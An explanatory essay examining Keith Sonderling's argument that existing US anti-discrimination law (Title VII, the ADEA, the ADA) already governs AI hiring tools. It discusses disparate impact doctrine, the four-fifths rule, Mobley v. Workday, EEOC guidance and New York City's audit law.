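# Keith Sonderling's argument that existing anti-discrimination law already governs AI hiring tools

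## Who is Keith Sonderling, and which laws does he say already apply?

Keith Sonderling is the US Secretary of Labor and a former member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the main US laws against job discrimination. For years he has argued that those laws already govern AI hiring tools, software that uses statistical or machine-learning methods to target job advertisements or to screen, score or rank applicants. While he was a commissioner, he said in Rocket-Hire's *EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling's Take on Ethics & Regulation* that a company's "liability is going to be the same" whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. He also wants employers to check their own tools and fears that new regulation would stifle innovation, which Chartable's *Deregulating AI in HR* calls a "deregulatory approach".

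That position combines three claims: that existing law applies to AI hiring tools, that it is sufficient to deal with the discrimination they can cause, and that new AI-specific rules would do harm. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC for most of Sonderling's time there, accepts the first claim but rejects the other two. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) relies on the Civil Rights Act as a check on automated hiring, but only until Congress passes new laws that address the risks in full. In Upturn's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*, advocates also agree that federal employment law covers automated systems as it covers traditional methods, and they ask the EEOC for more guidance. Showing that the law applies therefore doesn't show that it is sufficient. Even if it is sufficient, new rules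 wouldn't necessarily be harmful, since they might merely repeat what employers already have to do.

### From employers' lawyer to Secretary of Labor

Sonderling practiced law in Florida for nearly ten years as a management-side lawyer, representing companies in disputes with workers, according to Kelley and Riboni (2025) in *What To Expect From Trump's Deputy Labor Secretary Pick*. (Kelley served as Sonderling's chief counsel, so their account of him is friendly.) In 2017 he joined the Labor Department and served as deputy and acting head of the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the minimum wage and overtime laws.

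While he was acting head, the division launched a program that encouraged voluntary self-audits by employers. Employers who found underpayments reported them and paid the back wages under the department's supervision. In return, they faced a smaller risk of penalties, and the affected workers gave up private suits over the same violations. According to the biography in the Federalist Society's *Keith E. Sonderling*, the program yielded more than $7 million for nearly eleven thousand workers. He later recommended self-audits for AI as well.

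The Senate confirmed Sonderling to the EEOC in 2020. He held a Republican seat on the five-member commission and was its vice chair until January 2021. He never chaired the commission, and he spoke about AI as one commissioner. He left in August 2024, leaving three Democrats and one Republican, according to the Workplace Class Action Blog's *Commissioner Sonderling to Depart from EEOC in August 2024* (2024).

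He returned to the Labor Department as Deputy Secretary in March 2025 and became Acting Secretary in April 2026, when Lori Chavez-DeRemer resigned. The Senate confirmed him as Secretary on September 30, 2026, by 47 votes to 41 (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*, 2026). His official biography, the Department of Labor's *Keith Sonderling*, lists wages, workplace safety and benefits among the department's enforcement duties. The EEOC, a separate agency, is the main enforcer of the discrimination statutes his argument is about, so his post does not put him in charge of them.

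### The tools

Employers now use software at several stages of hiring. Advertising platforms predict which users will respond to a job advertisement and show it to them. Résumé screeners extract skills and work history from an application, compare them with the job description or the records of past employees, and produce a score. Recruiters may then read only the highest-scoring applications. Chatbots answer applicants' questions and schedule interviews. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021) also mentions automated video interviews. Some products try to predict how well an applicant would do in the job. The Washington Examiner's *Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring learned by artificial intelligence* reports that 83% of large employers use AI for some type of employee decision, though that figure covers more than hiring. Many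 employers buy these tools from vendors and know little about how they work.

### What the three statutes forbid

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under the text in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, an employer may not refuse to hire someone because of one of these traits. It also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants on that basis in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities. The word "classify" is relevant to software that sorts applicants long before anyone rejects them.

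Title VII covers employers with at least fifteen employees, their agents, labor unions and employment agencies. An employment agency is anyone who regularly, with or without pay, finds workers for an employer or job openings for workers. The definitions don't mention software vendors, so a vendor that sells a tool to an employer's hiring department is covered only if it fits one of these categories, most plausibly agent or employment agency.

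The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over. It applies to employment agencies, unions, and employers with at least twenty employees, and forbids them to reject applicants because of age. It also forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference based on age.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), like Title VII, covers employers with at least fifteen employees. It bans discrimination against qualified people with disabilities in application procedures and hiring decisions, and it restricts the medical questions an employer may ask before making an offer. It also requires reasonable accommodation, which is a change to the job or the application process that gives a disabled person a fair chance, unless the change would cause the employer undue hardship. With an AI hiring tool, that might mean more time on a timed test or a conversation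 with a recruiter instead of a scored video.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

All three statutes forbid disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An employer would do this if it set a résumé filter to reject women or told an advertising platform to hide a vacancy from everyone over 50. Under Title VII, the trait need only be one motivating factor among several, and the employer cannot use business necessity as a defense.

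Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that the employer cannot justify, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1971. The abridged opinion in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971) sets out the facts. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that it had formerly given only to white workers. White applicants met the requirements at a much higher rate than Black applicants, who had long received inferior schooling under segregation. The company had not meaningfully studied whether either requirement predicted performance, though a vice president testified that they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. Employees who had never met the requirements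 were doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

The court of appeals had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem employment procedures" that hold minority groups back and do not measure ability to do the job. Employers could still use tests, but they had to show that a test with such effects was related to the work.

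In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these claims harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion on the worker throughout. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote a three-step test into Title VII. Suppose an employer uses software to score 200 men and 200 women, then interviews the 100 men and 60 women who score above a cutoff.

1. A rejected woman who sues must prove that a particular employment practice, here the score and its cutoff, causes the disparity. If the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception could matter a good deal for a model that blends hundreds of inputs into a single number.
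2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A vendor's assurance that the product finds good people would be thin support, much like the vice president's testimony in *Griggs*.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative practice that would meet the employer's needs with less discriminatory effect, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

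The employer in the example could not fix the problem by lowering the cutoff score for women, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer would have to change the tool for everyone or defend it. The remedies also depend on the type of claim. A plaintiff who proves intentional discrimination can seek compensatory and punitive damages, while a disparate impact claim leads to back pay and court orders.

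The ADEA gives employers an easier defense. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that older workers can bring disparate impact claims, but an employer defeats one by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to show business necessity, and a less discriminatory alternative does not by itself rule out the defense. The law's reach over hiring software is also seriously limited because applicants in parts of the country may have no such claim. Two federal appeals courts, in 2016 and 2019, read the provision to protect existing employees but not job applicants.

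The ADA covers tests and selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, either "an individual with a disability" or a class of disabled people. A man with a stutter who fails a video interview because the software scores fluency therefore does not need statistics about other people who stutter to challenge the result. The employer must show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would have let him meet it. A tool can violate the ADA in its treatment of a single applicant even if it produces nearly equal results for men and women and for every racial group.

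### What the EEOC can do

Under section 706 of Title VII, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Title VII of The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended*, enforcement starts with a charge, a formal accusation against an employer, agency or union. Either a worker or a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can file one. *AI Hiring Tools Could Draw Increased EEOC Scrutiny* (Butler and White, 2021) reports Sonderling's 2021 remark that the EEOC might use commissioner charges to open AI investigations that no worker had requested. Such charges suit hiring software because a rejected applicant may never learn that a program scored the application.

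The EEOC notifies the employer and investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it must try to settle the matter by conciliation. If that fails, it can sue a private employer in federal court, while the Justice Department handles Title VII suits against state and local governments. Workers can also sue once they have gone through the charge process, whether or not the EEOC finds reasonable cause.

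The EEOC cannot issue binding substantive rules under Title VII. Congress gave it power to make only procedural regulations under that law, as the Supreme Court noted in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), although it can write substantive regulations under the ADEA and the ADA. On race and sex discrimination it therefore works through guidance, an agency's published explanation of how existing law applies, which creates no new legal duty. When Sonderling was a commissioner, the EEOC could not have written a binding Title VII code for algorithms, but it could explain the law, enforce it or leave employers to work it out. In 2021 he complained to Bloomberg Law that it would be unfair to bring cases over these tools when the responsible agency "has said nothing".

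### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the best-known federal guidance on hiring tests, is much older than AI hiring tools. It sets out how to test a selection procedure for discrimination. The EEOC adopted the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission, the Justice Department and the Labor Department, which Sonderling now heads. Their future is in doubt because the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful. The OPM, the federal personnel office, noted that conclusion when it removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.

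Their best-known feature is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a group's selection rate when it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example above, the employer interviews 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below 80%. To meet the rule, the employer would have to interview 40% of the women, or 80 of them.

The ratio alone does not settle whether a tool has an adverse impact. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the EEOC (2024) says that a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If the employer had scored only ten men and ten women and interviewed five of the men and three of the women, the ratio would still be 60%, but chance could easily explain the gap. If a tool instead passes 50% of 20,000 men and 48% of 20,000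 women, the ratio is 96%, yet the gap is about four standard errors wide, far too large to attribute to chance, and 400 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Whether a two-point gap is practically significant is debatable, and the question is more likely to arise when software handles tens of thousands of applications.

If a procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines call for validation, which means evidence that it measures something the job requires. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait important to doing the job well. Evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may not be good enough for ranking, which matters for tools that rank every applicant. The guidelines also call for records of results by race, sex and ethnic group, and the agencies may infer adverse impact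 if an employer keeps none. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, so meeting the four-fifths rule for every group they do cover doesn't show an employer how its tool treats a 60-year-old or a blind applicant.

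## Why does he say an algorithm's decision is covered like a person's?

Sonderling's argument, which he set out most fully in his 2024 podcast interview with Rocket-Hire, is mainly about the employment decisions that the EEOC regulates. Since the 1960s the agency has dealt with decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal, and the bans on discrimination in those decisions apply however an employer reaches them. He conceded that the EEOC's staff are not technologists and don't know how to regulate a technology, but they do know how to regulate an employment decision. In his view, existing law therefore covers a new way of making these decisions, and no new statute is needed.

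Sonderling then has to show that a hiring tool produces employment decisions. This is easy to show for a program that rejects applications by itself. He takes the same view of a program that only assists, for example by giving a recruiter a ranked list, because an employment action follows in either case. This matters because an employer could otherwise put almost any tool beyond the law by having a recruiter approve its results. Title VII's separate ban on classifying applicants by a protected trait also supports his argument.

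Sonderling argues that the EEOC can judge a hiring decision without knowing how an algorithm reached it, which even the vendor may not know when the tool is a large machine-learning model. He says the agency has never needed that knowledge, because it can look at what the employer put in (the applicant pool and the skills it asked for) and what came out (each group's selection rate). In his view, what the algorithm did in between matters no more than "what the human brain did" when a manager chose. He had made the same argument in 2023, when he told the Washington Examiner that black-box questions were "beyond our scope" but the outcome was "right in our wheelhouse".

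So the employer is liable whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. It can't defend itself by saying that ChatGPT picked the candidate or that the vendor holds the records. In *Deregulating AI in HR*, a podcast interview with the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, he said the employer is liable whether the bias comes from a prejudiced supervisor, an algorithm built on incomplete data, or a person who uses an algorithm to spread their own bias.

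The comparison with the brain works for disparate impact, where intent is irrelevant, but not well for disparate treatment. In a disparate treatment case, the applicant has to prove what the manager was thinking, usually from remarks, emails or the better treatment of similar people. Software has no motive of its own, so the applicant has to find one in the people who designed the tool, chose its settings or kept using it. The tool's inputs will sometimes reveal that motive. But if a model picks up a bias that nobody intended, disparate impact is likely to be the only claim available under Title VII or the ADEA, and Sonderling's argument then depends on the strength of that doctrine.

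### His examples under each statute

Sonderling's main Title VII example is training data. If nearly everyone in the applicant pool or the current workforce is of one race or sex, a program trained on their records may treat that trait as the mark of a good candidate. Deleting the race and sex fields may not fix this, because a zip code or a college can act as a proxy for them. He also mentions cameras that read dark skin less well than light skin, which could lower a Black applicant's score in a video interview regardless of their answers. Both problems can occur without anyone intending to discriminate.

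His ADEA example involves a deliberate choice. Advertisers can lawfully aim shoes or electronics at the people most likely to buy them, and routinely do. But an employer that uses the same settings to show a vacancy only to people aged 20 to 25 may give a qualified worker over 40 an age discrimination claim. Sonderling considers this worse in one respect than the old newspaper advertisements that openly excluded women, because women who read those could see what the employer was doing. A lawsuit the EEOC filed in 2022 is simpler still, because the alleged rule is explicit and finding the discrimination doesn't require analyzing how an algorithm works. According to the Washington Examiner, the agency alleged that three English-language tutoring organizations had set their software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and had turned away more than 200 applicants that way.

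As an example under the ADA, Sonderling describes a video tool that scores how often applicants smile, and an applicant who can't smile. This example fits poorly with his advice to look at results, because rejecting one person with facial paralysis hardly changes the figures for a pool of 1,000, and the employer may not know which applicants have a disability. To spot the problem, someone has to look at the tool's criteria and find out that it scores smiling.

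Sonderling thinks software differs from people mainly in scale. A manager who wanted no women once had to search paper résumés for female-sounding names, which was slow and left some cases in doubt. The same manager can now use a program to remove every woman from the pool in a few clicks, which is why Sonderling says AI can "discriminate more than any one individual human being". He also thinks the tools can prevent discrimination on a large scale by finding qualified people whom recruiters usually overlook. Unlike a manager's gut feeling, they leave a record of what the program looked for. That is true of a fixed filter or a list of required skills, but for a model with millions of learned weights the record may explain very little, and his case then depends on outcomes again.

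### Why passing the four-fifths rule isn't enough

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a résumé screener advances 180 of the men (30%) and 80 of the women (20%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Could chance explain the gap? Overall, 260 of 1,000 applicants advance, a rate of 0.26. The standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce between groups this large, is then

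√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.028

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 3.5 times that. Statisticians usually start to doubt chance at about two.

Now suppose a larger employer screens 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and advances 1,800 of the men (30%) and 1,040 of the women (26%). The ratio is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. But with ten times as many applicants, the standard error shrinks to about 0.009, so the gap of 0.04 is about 4.3 standard errors. The evidence against chance is stronger than it was for the smaller employer, although the gap is less than half the size. If the women had advanced at the men's rate, another 160 of them would have gone through.

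This is why Sonderling objects when people treat the rule as a "get out of jail free card". He points to the EEOC's 1979 questions and answers, under which the rule is one of many tests and the agency may use another. He says that no single standard is universally accepted, and that a case that gets to court becomes a battle between statistical experts.

He also insists that the figures must come from the particular employer and job. Data that a vendor combines from several customers means "absolutely nothing" to the EEOC, he says. Pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer. If the smaller employer above shares a vendor with a second customer that advances 120 of 400 men and 220 of 600 women, the two together advance 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. A pooled audit would show equal rates even though the first employer advances women at two-thirds of the men's rate.

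An employer with a bad ratio may still avoid liability if it can justify the requirement behind it. Suppose the screener advances fewer women because the employer asked for ten years' experience with a certain program, and fewer of the women have it. The employer could defend the requirement with records showing that people with ten years' experience do this job better. It could still lose if it had refused a five-year minimum that would have met its needs with a smaller gap. Sonderling imagines investigators visiting two companies. One can explain why it chose the vendor, what data it used and why its business needed the skills it asked for. The other can say only that the vendor promised diversity and better hiring. He strongly suggests that he would rather defend the first.

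This stage is harder with a learned model than he suggests. An employer can defend a requirement of ten years' experience because everyone understands it. If a model weighs hundreds of features that nobody selected, the employer has to defend the score as a whole, most likely by showing that it correlates with job performance. The rejected applicant has a worse problem, because it is difficult to propose a less discriminatory version of a model without being able to examine it.

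### Can the vendor be liable too?

Sonderling says the employer is liable. In the 2024 interview he said that the EEOC's jurisdiction covers employers, unions and staffing agencies, the only groups that can make an employment decision, and doesn't cover vendors of hiring software. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing that position in California against Workday, whose personnel software includes tools for screening applicants.

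The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives the facts as the plaintiff alleges them. Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

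In April 2024, while Sonderling was still a commissioner, the EEOC sided with Mobley on whether the statutes could cover Workday. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* describes the filing as apparently the agency's first amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) on AI bias. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) takes no position on whether Mobley's allegations are true. The EEOC argues that if they are, Workday could be an employment agency, because it screens and refers applicants, or an agent, because employers have handed it part of the decision. The EEOC also argues that Workday could be an "indirect employer", a company that controls access to jobs at another employer. The leading precedent for that theory is a 1973 case about a hospital that had kept a male nurse from female patients who wanted to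 hire him.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024 and did not need to rule on the indirect employer theory. She rejected the employment agency theory because Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and screening applicants is not the same as finding them. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and several appeals courts had already held agents liable for functions that employers delegated to them. Lin based her decision on the function, here rejecting candidates or moving them forward, regardless of whether a person or a program performed it. Distinguishing between software and human decision-makers, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She excluded tools that play no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over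 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent.

Lin's reasoning is close to Sonderling's and gives his main claim strong judicial support, but it also undermines his list. If the law regulates the decision and not the technology, it is hard to see why a company whose product makes the decision should be exempt because it sells software. Sonderling may have been simplifying for a podcast audience, since EEOC guidance from 2022 and 2023, which the brief cites, had already warned that a vendor could be an employer's agent.

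A hypothetical that Lin put to Workday at the hearing also poses a problem for Sonderling's conclusion. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. So unless the vendor is liable as an agent, nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination, and the employer faces at most a disparate impact claim. Workday suggested waiting for Congress to fix this, but Lin replied that Congress already had, by including "agent" in the definition of "employer."

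The ruling is limited because Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and her reading of the statutes doesn't bind other courts. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects is not the same as intending them.

### Proving that the tool did it

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. But it had told the plaintiffs that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that Mobley's theory covers any participation in the decision, even by a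 tool that can't reject anyone by itself. This supports Sonderling's argument about tools that only assist in a decision. The order decided little else. Mobley had to meet only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar", and the immediate result was a notice to potential members.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the challenged features and nearly 500 had not, yet the applicants report the same rejections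 and silence from both. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail everywhere, so the same person could be rejected by both sets of employers even if the software lowered the odds at the 112. A real test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained contains no ages.

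Sonderling's advice to judge a tool by its results works only if someone can get those results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Sonderling says an employer under EEOC investigation can't use that excuse, but the plaintiffs in a private suit against a vendor have had much more difficulty overcoming it. Lin will hear both of Workday's November motions on March 9, 2027.

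### Older applicants

Mobley's age claim also depends on the unsettled question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. The relevant provision forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. The matching provision of Title VII mentions applicants as well as employees. The full Eleventh Circuit, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), and the full Seventh Circuit, in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), concluded that the ADEA provision does not cover outside applicants. *Kleber* concerned a vacancy for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience, a limit that software could enforce without processing a birthdate.

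Lin disagreed with those courts and held on March 6, 2026, that applicants can bring such claims (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had pointed out that Congress considered amending the ADEA to cover applicants and never did. Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments from failed bills. Workday also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin replied that judges may still be persuaded by an agency's reading, and she found the EEOC's long-standing view that the ADEA protects applicants persuasive. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" because a hiring policy that no applicant can challenge would defeat the purpose of the law. That is too dismissive, since two full appeals courts have reached the same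 conclusion as Workday. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a later appeal could still defeat the age claim.

For now, a résumé scorer that unintentionally favors recent graduates may expose an employer to a federal disparate impact claim from a rejected 58-year-old in San Francisco but not from one in Chicago or Miami. Sonderling's hidden job advertisement is different, because choosing an age range is intentional, and the ADEA protects applicants everywhere from intentional discrimination. The split is consistent with his view that software and people face the same rules, since a Chicago recruiter who favored recent graduates by hand, without meaning to exclude older people, would be just as safe from a disparate impact claim. This gap in coverage weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient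 more than the claim that it applies to algorithms.

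## Why does he prefer guidance and self-audits to new AI laws?

Sonderling thinks most new AI laws would add little to the duties employers already have. *The Promise and The Peril* (Sonderling, Kelley and Casimir, 2022), a law review article he co-wrote while he was a commissioner, recommends a "deregulatory approach" that would keep innovation going and leave Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA in place. An opinion piece he co-wrote, quoted in the Podbean notes to his podcast interview with Eightfold AI, says this approach "properly utilizes the existing employment discrimination framework" and the resources agencies already have. The government would explain and enforce the existing laws, and employers would check their own tools.

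Part of the case against new laws is that legislators have drafted them badly. Since 2020 Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyze a video interview, explain how it works and get their consent. In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025), Kelley and Andrew Rogers, who runs the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, repeat the 2022 article's objections to that law. The law doesn't define AI or set a penalty, and it leaves unclear whether an employer may reject someone who refuses consent. In 2024 Sonderling made nearly the opposite complaint to Rocket-Hire, that the consent requirements make the technology almost impossible to use. Both complaints can be true, because a law can burden careful employers and still fail to deter careless ones. But vagueness and a lack of penalties are reasons to draft a law better rather than to go without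 one.

One of his three other reasons is that preparing for future laws distracts employers from the laws that bind them today. Focusing on current law was sensible advice for a personnel department in 2022, but that doesn't show that a new law would do harm.

Another reason he gives is that government agencies don't know enough about AI to regulate it well. This is in tension with his view that the EEOC can judge a tool by its inputs and results without understanding the algorithm. If he is right about that, legislators wouldn't need to understand the algorithm either to make employers report those results. The lack of expertise is mainly an argument against laws that dictate how to build a model.

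His last reason is that companies already know how to govern themselves. In his interview with Eightfold AI, he compared a hiring system to a bank vault that only a few trusted people can enter. He thinks employers should restrict who can use the system and train those people in discrimination law. He also recommends testing a tool on the employer's own data before using it and every year afterward, as the data and the jobs change. In *Filling the Void*, Sonderling and Kelley (2023) want private companies to lead this work in collaboration with government. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes one such effort, a set of best practices that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, drew up with vendors including LinkedIn and Workday. Vendors can revise such a document much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but a rejected applicant can't enforce it.

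### The model from wage law

Sonderling's years at the Wage and Hour Division strongly influenced his preference for guidance and self-audits. The division issues opinion letters, which are written answers to people who ask how the law applies to particular facts. In a 2019 letter, it approved payroll software that rounded employees' clock-in and clock-out times because the rounding would not underpay workers over time. Sonderling and Kelley (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, cite this letter as a way to apply a 1938 statute to modern workplaces without amending it.

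A letter also protects the employer, because the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 gives an employer that relies in good faith on the division's written interpretation a defense against a wage claim. Block points out in *An Opinion on WHD Opinion Letters* that the defense holds even if a court later disagrees with the agency. Critics call the letters "get out of jail free cards", the phrase Sonderling himself used against the four-fifths rule. Sonderling and Kelley reply that a letter only clarifies the law, that many letters go against the employer, and that the agency is at fault if it has misread the statute. Even if the agency is at fault, the underpaid worker still loses the money.

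Use of the letters has varied with the party in power. According to Littler's *US Department of Labor Expands Opinion Letter Program*, the division issued 80 from 2018 to the end of Trump's first term and eight under Biden. In June 2025, Deputy Secretary Sonderling used *How opinion letters empower workers and employers* (2025) to announce a relaunch of the program across several Labor Department agencies. None of those agencies enforces Title VII, the ADEA or the ADA. The EEOC can issue its own letters, and Title VII gives employers who rely on one a similar good-faith defense, but the ADA doesn't. According to HR Dive's summary of the 2022 article, the EEOC issued five letters after April 2020.

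Letters from the EEOC would suit some questions about hiring software better than others. The agency could say whether a personality test counts as a medical examination, and that answer would remain valid for years. But it couldn't say in advance that a résumé screener is free of disparate impact, because the vendor may retrain the model or the applicant pool may change.

The self-audit program, PAID (Payroll Audit Independent Determination), is harder to apply to hiring. Nearly eleven thousand workers received roughly $7 million through it, or about $640 each. A court can award unpaid wages, an equal sum in damages, and legal fees, so a worker who accepted $640 gave up the chance of another $640 in damages. Workers could refuse the money and keep their right to sue. The program was probably a good deal for many of them, since they might never have learned that their employer owed them anything.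 The Labor Department ended it in January 2021 and revived it in July 2025.

A payroll audit shows which workers the employer underpaid and by how much, but an audit of a hiring tool can't show who lost a job or what they are owed. The résumé screener advanced 30% of 600 men and 20% of 400 women. At the men's rate, 40 more women would have advanced, but nobody can say which 40, or which of them would have been hired. The employer can change the tool for future applicants but has no obvious way to compensate past ones. Employers also have less reason to audit their hiring than their payroll. PAID offered a smaller risk of penalties to employers that reported their own violations, whereas an employer that finds a disparity in its hiring has created evidence that a plaintiff may try to obtain.

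### What he wanted from the EEOC

In 2021 Sonderling asked the government to do more. He called the EEOC's silence unfair and raised the possibility of commissioner charges. He also told Bloomberg Law that the agency needed to provide "guidelines or answers or clarity on exactly how our laws apply". Eight weeks later EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows announced an initiative on AI in employment, according to Crowell & Moring's *EEOC Joins the List of Executive Branch Agencies Launching Initiatives* (2021).

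It led to two main documents. The first, in May 2022, dealt with the ADA and described three ways an employer could break the law with a hiring tool. The employer might fail to accommodate an applicant who needs a different format. It might use a tool that screens out a disabled person who could do the job, such as a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment, including a person who stopped working for treatment. Or the tool might ask about health before a job offer. The EEOC also warned that a vendor's claim that a product is "bias-free" may refer only to race and sex, and it encouraged employers to tell applicants what a tool measures and how to ask for an alternative.

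The second document, issued in May 2023, covered disparate impact under Title VII. The EEOC explained that the Uniform Guidelines apply to algorithms that employers use to select people, and that passing the four-fifths rule doesn't guarantee compliance. It urged employers to ask vendors what testing they had done and to keep running self-audits. It also said that developers often produce several versions of a model that perform about equally well, and that an employer that passes over a less discriminatory version may be liable.

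This is close to what Sonderling had asked for, but he had no vote on it. Kelley and Rogers report that the chair issued all the Biden-era AI guidance without putting it to the commission. Sonderling complained at a January 2023 hearing about the shortage of employers' views, according to CHRO Association's *EEOC Hearing Focuses on AI Discrimination*. Still, he told Rocket-Hire in 2024 that "we" had put out guidelines on disparate impact and offered listeners a link.

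Kelley and Rogers are much less generous. They call the agencies' efforts "milquetoast" and say the guidance did little more than confirm the obvious point that existing law applies to AI. Sonderling had spent years telling employers that, and the chatbot example goes well beyond it. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. Title VII's good-faith defense covers only employers who rely on an interpretation approved by the commission itself, so following these documents did not give employers that defense. A chair's document is also easy to withdraw. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that the EEOC took its AI documents off its website in January 2025.

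### New York City's audit law

Sonderling has criticized Local Law 144 in more detail than any other AI law. New York City passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. TechTarget's *Federal regulators urge HR to perform AI bias audits* attributes a delay in enforcement to arguments over the final wording. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify applicants.

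Speaking to Rocket-Hire, Sonderling objected that the audit covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age, disability or religion. It also doesn't cover pay or dismissals. An employer without enough data of its own may use data pooled from a vendor's other customers, which he considers meaningless. An employer could therefore pass the audit, feel a "false sense of security", and then face an EEOC investigation over a group the audit didn't cover.

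These are mostly reasons for a broader law. The 2022 article, as Kelley and Rogers quote it, calls the ordinance a "missed opportunity" that "leaves important forms of discrimination unaddressed", a criticism that advocates of deregulation would be unlikely to make.

His remaining objection, that the city "didn't come up with a new standard," fits his position better. To measure bias, the city borrowed the comparison of selection rates that the EEOC has used since 1978. The law adds a yearly schedule, an outside auditor and publication of the results. As his interviewer pointed out, it doesn't make an employer fix a bias that the audit finds. Nor does it make the employer show that the tool measures anything relevant to the job. Title VII imposes both requirements, so an employer that publishes a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

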